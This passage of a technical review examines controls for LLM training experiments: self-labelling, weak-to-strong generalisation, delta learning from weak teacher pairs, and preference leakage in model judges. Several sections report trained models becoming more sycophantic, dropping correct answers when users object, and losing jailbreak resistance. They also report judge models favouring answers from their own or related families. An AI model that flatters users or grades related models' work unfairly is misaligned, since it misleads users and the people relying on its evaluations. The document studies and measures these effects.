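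One possible source of the mathematics gains is the teacher's instructions to reason independently, try different approaches and backtrack where necessary, which the student's prompt lacks. Both arms in the table include those instructions. An arm with the instructions but not the solution would test this explanation.

Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Shrestha and Tessier ran a second set of experiments with this mode on for the teacher and off for the student. The 8B student's AIME 2024 score rose from 25.0 to 65.3 when the teacher had the correct solution and to 63.6 when it had none.

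That large gain from self-teaching came mostly from the student learning to do without thinking mode what it could already do with it. With thinking switched on, the untrained model already scored 74.7, and training without solutions raised this only to 76.7. No stronger model was involved, and the student gained little new ability. The reference did help the 4B student, which scored 56.7 on AIME 2024 with it and 41.9 without.

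Shrestha and Tessier also varied the source of the teacher's reference. With a non-thinking teacher and a smaller training set, the 8B student scored 61.1 on AIME 2024 when the reference was the dataset's solutions, 69.4 when it was reasoning that the 8B model had written in thinking mode, and 63.3 when it was reasoning from a related 32B model. Only the 8B model's reasoning was significantly better than the dataset's solutions. With abstract hints from the 32B model, which left out the working and the answer, the score fell to 31.1.

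Each condition had one training run, so the tests cover variation between problems but not between runs. In evaluation, the students with a non-thinking teacher also used a different repetition penalty from the untrained model. The penalty difference doesn't affect the comparison between correct and wrong solutions, because both arms used the same setting.

Shuffling could also test other kinds of extra context. If a reviewer's hints, like those in Cursor's training method, carry useful information about particular mistakes, hints swapped in from unrelated tasks should work less well.

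### When the student labels badly

Self-labelling can reinforce the student's faults along with its strengths. BCT reduced sycophancy in experiments by Irpan and colleagues, but raised it by 10.0 points on average in those by Africa and Mani. Africa and Mani suggest that their students were already so sycophantic that their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping only prompts that the student had originally handled safely. That filter is part of the method, and researchers should report who or what applied it.

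Africa and Mani derive a condition for when selection makes a fault worse. Let $S(y)$ be the score that a method gives an answer, and let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault:

$$\eta(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{fault} \mid S(y) = s\big)$$

The highest of $k$ scores tends to rise as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ rises with the score, picking the top answer therefore selects the fault more often, and adding candidates makes this worse. If $\eta$ falls with the score, selection reduces the fault. A researcher can estimate how $\eta$ varies with the score before training by scoring a batch of answers and checking them for the fault. In most of their experiments, $\eta$ barely varied with the score, which is one reason they attribute the changes more to the self-generated text than to the choice among answers.

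Using an outside scorer doesn't remove the danger. When a separate reward model picked among the students' answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs ($p = 0.0004$), although the average rise was just 1.5 points. Such a run also isn't a self-labelling control, because the reward model has its own training data and its choices may reflect information that the student lacks.

A failed self-labelling run is also hard to interpret, because the method may be useless without a better teacher or the student may be a poor judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as using a model's estimate in place of the probability that a person prefers one response, so bias or overconfidence in the model distorts what the student learns. Small models are especially likely to judge poorly. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying the more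 helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, and the small labellers in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* were more easily influenced by the order of the responses.

Suppose a student labels 100 pairs and gets 60 right. The 40 wrong labels cancel 40 of the correct ones, leaving a surplus of 20. A labeller that gets 90 right leaves a surplus of 80. With the same number of pairs, the student's labels give a much weaker signal, so a small study could easily miss a method that works.

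Researchers can check the student's labels by comparing a sample of them with human labels or known answers. If the labels are accurate and the student still doesn't improve, the result counts against the method. If their accuracy is close to chance, a better test is to have a stronger critic label the student's own responses instead. If the student improves only with the critic's labels, the method depends on labels the student can't yet produce.

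## Using teachers no stronger than the student

Instead of self-labelling, researchers can take the data from other models that are no more capable than the student. This resembles training a frontier model, where the available teachers are people, older models and smaller models.

A student that only copies a teacher no stronger than itself should not improve. If the student does improve, the method is the more likely cause. This inference holds only if the teacher is no better than the student at the skill being measured, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a teacher's advantage in that skill. The inference also fails if a stronger model ranked the teacher's answers, or if the student had already learned the skill from a stronger model and the training only brought it out.

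### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they put a small model in the person's place:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
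2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. They called its score the ceiling.

Their metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

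If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

The large models consistently outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. An extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, where the model learns to predict which ChatGPT reply people prefer. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to real alignment training. No method worked in every setting.

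PGR doesn't include the student's score before training. In the example above, a student that rose from 69 to 70 would get the same 0.5 as one that rose from 50 to 70. It measures how much of the student's ability the weak labels brought out, not how much the student improved. PGR is also unstable when the gap is small. A one-point change in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 if the gap is 2 points.

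*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) later showed theoretically that the student's improvement over its teacher roughly equals their misfit, which is how much the trained student still disagrees with the teacher's labels. A student that reproduced every label would also reproduce every mistake. Burns and colleagues had already seen this link between improvement and disagreement in their experiments.

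### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Burns and colleagues trained the student to imitate a weak teacher and relied on the student to do so imperfectly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used two weak teachers instead. It proposed that a student can learn from the difference in quality (the delta) between two responses even if both are worse than what the student could write itself.

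Their first test used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They removed every response from models ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Imitating the chosen responses therefore can't explain the gain. However, the dataset's preference labels came from a strong model, so only the models that generated the responses were weak.

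A second experiment used no critic. The 8B model and its 3B sibling answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers always used the 8B model's answer as the chosen response. As a result, no chosen response was better than what the student could already write.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
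| DPO with the pairs reversed | 63.2 |

The reversed pairs contain the same text and give the student the same amount of training, so the 1.1-point difference between the last two rows comes from which answer the researchers labelled as better. This is a clean design, but the gain over the untrained model is only 0.4 points. About half of that gain comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test, which rose by 1.8 points. *Olmo 3* reports that rerunning IFEval gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Confirming the result would take more training runs.

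Geng and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with a much larger effect. They scored each response by its number of bold section headings, with more being better. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings in the chosen response | Headings in the rejected response | Headings the student then wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
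| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The last row is a zero-difference control. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the student, so the increase to 81.1 wasn't a general effect of DPO. Pairs of three and two headings taught the student that more headings are better, rather than to write exactly three, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

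### Why the difference helps

Pan and colleagues' formula for what DPO learns explains this pattern. With $\beta = 1$, ideal DPO training multiplies the student's probability of each response by the ratio of the better teacher's probability to the worse teacher's, then rescales the results to sum to one. It therefore changes the student only where the teachers differ, whereas SFT would train the student to imitate the better teacher.

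Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one. The student is right 75% of the time, the better teacher 60% and the worse teacher 40%. The student's odds of being right are 3 to 1, and the ratio of the teachers' odds is 1.5 ÷ 0.667 = 2.25. DPO multiplies the student's odds by this ratio, to 6.75 to 1, or 87%. SFT on the better teacher's answers would lower the student to 60%. Reversed pairs would divide the student's odds by 2.25, lowering it to 57%, and pairs drawn from a single teacher would change nothing. Real runs move the student much less than this, but the order of the outcomes matches the experiments.

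The rejected responses have to come from the second weak teacher. If the student wrote them, DPO would train it towards the first weak teacher, just as SFT does.

Geng and colleagues also proved that the idea works in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each example is a point in a space with many dimensions, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it lies. The direction perpendicular to that plane, $\theta^*$, is the correct rule. A model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. A model that is 80% accurate is 36° away, one that is 70% accurate 54°, and one that is 60% accurate 72°.
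2. Two teachers label every example. The loss makes the stronger teacher's label more likely and the weaker teacher's label less likely. Where they agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements.
3. Averaged over all examples, each update moves the student in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's, with both scaled to length one.
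4. The part of this update that points towards $\theta^*$ is the difference between the cosines of the teachers' angles. For teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, it is $0.59 - 0.31 = 0.28$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however bad both are.
5. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. It can do enough harm to cancel the benefit if it points the same way as the student's own errors. With many dimensions this is unlikely, because unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

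The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, then under this geometry the 80% student can reach only about 80.2%. With much more training it would fall towards 57%, because the teachers' errors would eventually outweigh what it had learned, which is a reason to stop training early. If both teachers make the same kind of error, subtracting one from the other removes most of it, and the student could reach about 87%. This is a reason to take both teachers from one model family.

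### Replacing Tülu 3's strong supervisors

The largest experiment started from Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, whose preference data relied heavily on strong models. A pool of 22 models, including GPT-4o and 70-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, answered 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had completed only the SFT stage, from 57.2 to 63.0 across 11 benchmarks.

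Geng and colleagues kept the same student and prompts (apart from some duplicates), but had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct write every rejected one, with no model judging them. The student reached 63.4, which was equally good even though the chosen responses were of lower quality. GPT-4o rated the 3B model's responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original chosen responses.

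They then had GPT-4o relabel the small models' pairs. In 80.5% of pairs, it agreed with the rule that the larger model's answer is better, and DPO on its labels scored 62.9. Because the responses were held fixed, this directly tests the critic's contribution, and it shows no benefit from the stronger critic.

To find out what makes a pair useful, the researchers made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Student performance generally improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. However, pairs in which the 72B model's answers were chosen over the 32B or 14B model's made the student worse, possibly because both responses were better than the student's own and DPO lowered the probability of both.

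### Were the teachers really weaker?

The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5 to the student's 57.2, but on the MATH benchmark it scored 63.1 to the student's 31.2, so for mathematics this was ordinary training on data from a much better teacher. The table below splits each student's gain by whether the model that wrote the chosen responses had outscored the untrained student on that benchmark. The averages come from the study's detailed results, and the number of benchmarks is in brackets.

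| Models in each pair | Chosen model's average | Student after DPO | Mean gain where the chosen model was ahead | Mean gain elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | +8.1 (7) | +2.6 (4) |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | +8.4 (4) | +1.3 (7) |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | +8.7 (1) | +1.4 (10) |

In every row, the gain is several times larger where the chosen model was ahead. For the best pair, those seven benchmarks account for about 85% of the total improvement. The teacher's lead may not explain the whole difference, because the student was often weak on these benchmarks and so had more room to improve. Even so, the headline gain of 6.2 points overstates what weak teachers achieved. The last column gives a better estimate, which is positive for all three pairs.

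Some individual results are cleaner. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher, Llama 3.2 3B, was no better than the student, scoring 75.7 to the student's 76.0. DPO with the 3B model's answers chosen over a 1B model's raised the student's score to 81.5. According to Geng and Lambert's talk *Research in the Wild* (2026), the teacher-matched baseline, SFT on the same 3B answers, instead lowered the student's score to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4.

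Two models with equal scores may still solve different problems, so results with a clearly weaker teacher are more convincing. Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 on GSM8K, almost 10 points below the student, but training on pairs with its answers as the chosen responses still raised the student's score to 79.8. On IFEval, the 3B Qwen model scored 7.3 points below the student, and the student then gained 7.3 points.

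DPO on pairs from the same two Qwen models also raised another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with the original OLMo 2 preference data. This replication is less helpful for ruling out teacher quality, because the model that generated the chosen responses averaged 57.5, well above the student's starting score.

The students' earlier training matters too. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had been fine-tuned on responses written by people and by GPT-4o, so the weak pairs may have brought out skills that it had learned from GPT-4o but didn't use reliably. It also hadn't had any preference training, so it may have been easy to improve. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had completed Meta's full post-training, gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points from the weak pairs in the earlier experiments. A frontier developer refining a finished model should expect gains closer to those.

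### What else the pairs teach

A pair of models differs in many ways besides quality, and DPO can pick up any of them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easily a feature such as bullet points gives away the chosen response. If the model that writes the chosen responses uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the other model in a share $p_r$, a rule that looks only at the feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

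$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time without considering quality. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in style stays the same. When many models write the responses, each model may appear on either side of a pair, so these differences can partly cancel out.

Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in a preference dataset used to train OLMo2-1B-SFT. The original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised the student's average score by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The models that wrote the chosen responses included Qwen3-32B, so weak teachers weren't the reason for the failure. For some pairs, a simple classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected responses to GSM8K problems almost perfectly from formatting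 alone.

The original data differs from the single pairs in its judge and its variety of writers. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers used nine models without a judge. This did better than the average single pair for three of four students, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and still fell far short of the judged data.

These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single pairs matched judged data for two larger students. Response length may partly explain the conflict. The chosen responses in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of the pairs that Curci and colleagues made. But the models and training settings also differed, and nobody has yet run an experiment to determine which of these differences matter.

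The correctness of a teacher's answers may also matter less than the word "quality" suggests. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained on pairs of mathematics solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 57.26 when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong, and 56.63 when this was reversed. The difference would probably be larger if the student had learned mainly from the right answers. Correct labels alone therefore don't show what a student has learned from its pairs.

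For alignment, the biggest concern is that a model that scores better on benchmarks may behave worse in other ways. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The DPO stage raised this rate from 12% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. Training only on the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

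The reversal shows that the difference between the teachers caused the change, since the prompts and responses were the same. Looking through the data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because only 11 examples included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving up a correct answer. Across 15 teacher pairs, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

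Geng and colleagues saw something similar with jailbreaks when DPO on their best pairs lowered the student's average resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggested that this happened because the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. Their Llama results don't fit this explanation, because the 3B Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model (80.5 versus 74.4), yet training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers still lowered its resistance to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered resistance to 79.1, so the shared prompts probably explain part of the loss.

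### Olmo 3 used a stronger teacher

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for its Olmo 3 models, which makes the technique look proven at a larger scale. But the pairs no longer came from weak models. For the reasoning version, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* gives these averages over ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |
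| Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| 7B student before this stage | 70.3 |
| Student after more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The chosen model, Qwen3-32B, was 12.9 points ahead of the student on average and ahead on every benchmark. It also beat the SFT version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on 15 of 17 evaluations. The developers suggest that SFT hurt because the chosen responses were weaker than data the student had already seen, some of which came from DeepSeek-R1. That may be true, but the responses still came from a model stronger than the student.

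The comparison between DPO and SFT still shows a method effect of 8.4 points with a strong teacher, because both used the same chosen responses. The comparison doesn't show that the method would work without a strong teacher. The developers chose a single pair because few open reasoning models were available to form a larger pool.

For the ordinary chat version, the team combined delta learning with the older approach of having a strong model judge responses. Blank and colleagues describe a dataset of 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, another 125,000 built from GPT-4.1's rankings of responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Geng and Lambert explain that the GPT-4.1 portion first needed fixing, so the team made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one. The team was therefore using a strong judge again, but still sought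 a large difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

Geng and Lambert also found that one SFT model scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it. Researchers who pick a starting checkpoint by SFT score alone could therefore underestimate what a preference method can do.

### Weak teachers in RL and pretraining

A 2026 method called direct on-policy distillation applies the same subtraction to reinforcement learning. Researchers first run RL on a small model, where it costs less, and keep copies from before and after. A stronger student then writes its own responses, and each token $y_t$ earns a reward for how much RL changed its probability in the small model:

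$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3 on AIME 2024 after RL, and its 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50, near the teacher's. Rewarding the change between the teacher's checkpoints before and after RL instead raised the student's score to 63.1. Both runs used the same weak teacher, so the gain came from using the difference between checkpoints. But the teacher had learned from automatic checks of its answers, which are a reliable outside signal. The method is therefore more relevant to mathematics and code than to honesty, which is much harder to check.

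Weak models can also write ordinary training data. Nvidia did this in 2024 when it trained Nemotron-4 340B. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, generated the first round of synthetic data. The model trained on that data surpassed Mixtral and generated the next round. Nvidia also selected responses with a reward model shaped by human preference labels, so this example doesn't isolate what the weak teacher contributed.

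In pretraining, a student can learn from a weak teacher and from real text at the same time. For *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, the researchers trained students on a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first term rewards predicting the real next token, and the second rewards matching the teacher's probabilities. The baseline used $\alpha = 0$ with the same random seed and the same order of training data. This rules out data order as the cause of any difference between the students.

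The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3% relative to the baseline, but made it slightly worse at predicting text, by 1.2% on text like its training data and 0.5% on other text. A teacher of the student's size, trained on the same amount of data with a different seed, improved all three measures. The student's text prediction improved by 1.0% on text like its training data and 3.5% on other text, and its benchmark accuracy improved by 1.5%.

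The 1.3% gain could be noise. The researchers trained two ordinary 3.8-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens with different seeds, and the models' benchmark averages were 42.9 and 42.2, a difference of 1.7%. They also tried six values of $\alpha$ and reported the best one for each kind of evaluation, which favours the distilled student. They reached the same conclusions using one value for all the evaluations, but repeating the runs with several seeds would be a stronger check.

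The baseline doesn't match total compute either. Training the weak teacher and running it over the student's data takes about 38% as much compute as training the student. Using that compute to train on more text might have worked better. An ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.9 to 41.9 when its training data grew from 50 to 80 billion tokens. A developer that already has the weak teacher would avoid most of the extra compute.

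### How closely this resembles the frontier

A laboratory training its most capable model still has its two previous models, and it could pair their answers exactly as Geng and colleagues did. Burns and colleagues give a further reason for optimism, which is that a strong pretrained model may already have learned what good behaviour looks like, so its supervisors only need to draw that knowledge out.

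However, a small teacher distilled from a stronger model can pass on that model's way of answering, even if its own scores are low. *Olmo 3* attributes the Qwen 3 models' lead on knowledge tests mainly to distillation from Qwen's largest model. An older model that wasn't distilled from a stronger one would be a better stand-in for the supervision available at the frontier.

Burns and colleagues also point out that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may copy its supervisors' errors more readily than today's students copy a small model's. They add that their students had read plenty of text by capable people during pretraining. This may have made the right behaviour easy to bring out, whereas abilities beyond the human level might not appear in any text.

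Researchers in these experiments also know the right answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. Geng and colleagues tuned their training settings with ordinary benchmarks. A team working on tasks that nobody can grade would have no such way to tell which of two models is better or when to stop training. The logistic-regression example shows how much damage training for too long could do. Model size is a reasonable guide to mathematical ability, but in Blank and colleagues' experiments the larger model was often the more sycophantic one.

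In other ways, weak-model experiments underestimate how well a method can work. Frontier developers can run code, check proofs, consult experts and give people more time or AI assistance, so a method that fails with labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model might work well for them.

The benefit could also shrink as students improve. In the logistic-regression argument, the useful part of the update is proportional to $1-\alpha_0^2$, where $\alpha_0$ is the cosine of the angle between the student and the correct rule. This part is about 14 times smaller for a student that is 95% accurate than for one that is 80% accurate. The UltraFeedback experiment provides weak evidence of this effect, since the same weak pairs raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.6. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but training a series of stronger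 students on one fixed set of weak pairs would show how quickly the gain disappears.

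## Measuring results without favouring the teacher

Using the same teacher, prompts and training budget makes the training fair, but the evaluation can still favour one student. A model used as a judge may give higher scores to a student trained on the judge's own outputs, or on those of a related model, even if that student's answers are no better.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, defined this bias by changing the judge while keeping the student. Let $G$ be the model that generated the training data, and let $s_J(y\mid x)$ be the score that judge $J$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Judge $J$ is related to $G$. Judge $J'$ is unrelated to $G$ but equally good at assessing answers. Preference leakage occurs when the student's answers get a higher average score from the related judge:

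$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[s_J(y\mid x)\right] > \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[s_{J'}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The definition covers three kinds of relation between generator and judge:

- Same model. One model does both jobs.
- Inheritance. Developers made one of the models by fine-tuning the other or by training on its outputs.
- Same family. The two are versions or sizes of one product line, such as GPT, and share much of their design and pretraining data.

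To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each model's answers. The students were pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, because instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from other models. The students then answered questions from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, and the three teacher models judged their answers in pairs.

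Take two students and their two teachers. Let $w$ be the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges, $v$ its win rate when the other teacher judges, and $a$ the average of the two. If there are no ties, the study's leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{w-v}{4a(1-a)}$$

For evenly matched students the denominator is 1, so the score is the change in win rate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o beat the one taught by Gemini 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o judged, but only 36.8% when Gemini judged. This gives a leakage score of 18.4%. The table shows averages over the two benchmarks and includes a later experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

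| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

The bias is large for some pairs and absent for others. Each score combines the biases of two judges, so it can't show which judge is responsible. Human labels for 100 of the questions showed that Gemini was the most biased of the original three judges and Llama the least.

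Judges that differ in accuracy can also produce a positive leakage score without favouritism. Suppose one judge picks the better student 70% of the time and the other votes at random. If the better student is the first judge's own, the leakage score is 0.2/0.96, or about 21%. But random voting can't explain the AlpacaEval example, where each judge ranked its own student first.

The bias is larger when the judge is more closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model. It was still 19% to 22% when the training data came from a model that had learned from the judge, so leakage can pass through an intermediate teacher. The score fell to 8.9% with a judge from the same series as the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with a judge from an older series.

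The judges don't seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to identify them, they performed at about chance level or worse, while a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' answers had evidently acquired recognisable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score for Llama and Gemini only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Removing formatting had similar effects, while changing the wording had less effect.

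Li, Sun and colleagues also tested corrections on human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the student than its opponent. The difference was 17.8 points without correction, 18.3 after they told the judge to be impartial, 18.7 after paraphrasing and 15.6 when the judge reasoned before deciding. Estimating the bias on similar held-out comparisons and correcting for it worked best, lowering the difference to 7.3, but this needs suitable calibration data for each kind of question.

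### What later studies found

Related models can favour each other even without distillation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. They showed that a common measure of family bias is misleading. It compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other models' answers, but the result mostly tracks which family writes better answers (correlation 0.95). By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi looks unbiased (−0.4).

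A judge's bias toward its own model family can be measured by comparing its support for that family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias is therefore 7.6 points in both cases, and it ranges from 3.4 to 8.4 points across all four families. Judges' familiarity with the text may explain part of this bias. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from its own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

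Other measurements of self-preference are probably too high. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model, and checked whether the judge still voted for it. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 points of that was extra support for its own work. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 43.5%, of which 22.9 points was extra support. Much of the apparent self-preference was therefore poor judgement on hard questions. A leakage study could use the same control by substituting equally bad answers from a student of an unrelated teacher.

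Evidence on current judges is limited. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter students on dental hygiene coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a judge, favoured students taught by a model from its own family, its scores should have risen relative to those of the other judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. None of the seven metrics showed this rise in both students. But 1,000 examples may be enough to pass on a style, and no student learned from a different teacher, so the test could easily have missed a bias.

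Self-preference bias varies between judges in size and even in direction. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from a score.

### When the critic is also the judge

Using the critic as the final judge seems to favour the method under test, because the method's student was trained on the same preferences that determine its score. The SFT baseline can benefit even more if the critic also wrote the baseline's training answers. Let $L$ be the unearned advantage from training on the critic's labels and $A$ the unearned advantage from training on its answers.

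| SFT baseline copies | Method's answers come from | Method's labels come from | Net bias towards the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unrelated teacher | An unrelated teacher | The judge | $L$ |
| The judge | An unrelated teacher | The judge | $L - A$ |
| The judge | The judge | The judge | $L$, less whatever part of $A$ the method loses by imitating less |

The second row describes Sharma and colleagues' comparison between SFT on GPT-4's answers and GPT-4 feedback on a GPT-3.5 student. Li, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that $A$ is larger than $L$. Their leakage score was 23.6% for SFT on the judges' answers and 5.2% for SFT on human-written data followed by DPO on the judges' labels. If so, a judge in the second row would favour the SFT baseline, and a method that narrowly lost to it might actually be better.

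However, 5.2% probably understates $L$, because the leakage score misses any preference that both judges share. If both critics favour long answers, DPO makes both students wordier and both judges score them higher for it, so the leakage score doesn't change. Finding the net direction therefore requires rescoring both arms with a judge that supplied neither answers nor labels.

### Choosing a judge, or avoiding one

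*CoEval* (2026) requires every judge to come from a different vendor than the student. For distilled students, the rule should exclude the teacher's vendor too. Otherwise, a GPT model could judge a Qwen model trained on GPT's answers.

Excluding judges related to the teacher leaves fewer capable judges. Those that remain may still have a hidden relation to it, since developers rarely disclose all their training data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. Agreement between two judges does not prove that they are independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that they may agree because they learned from the same sources.

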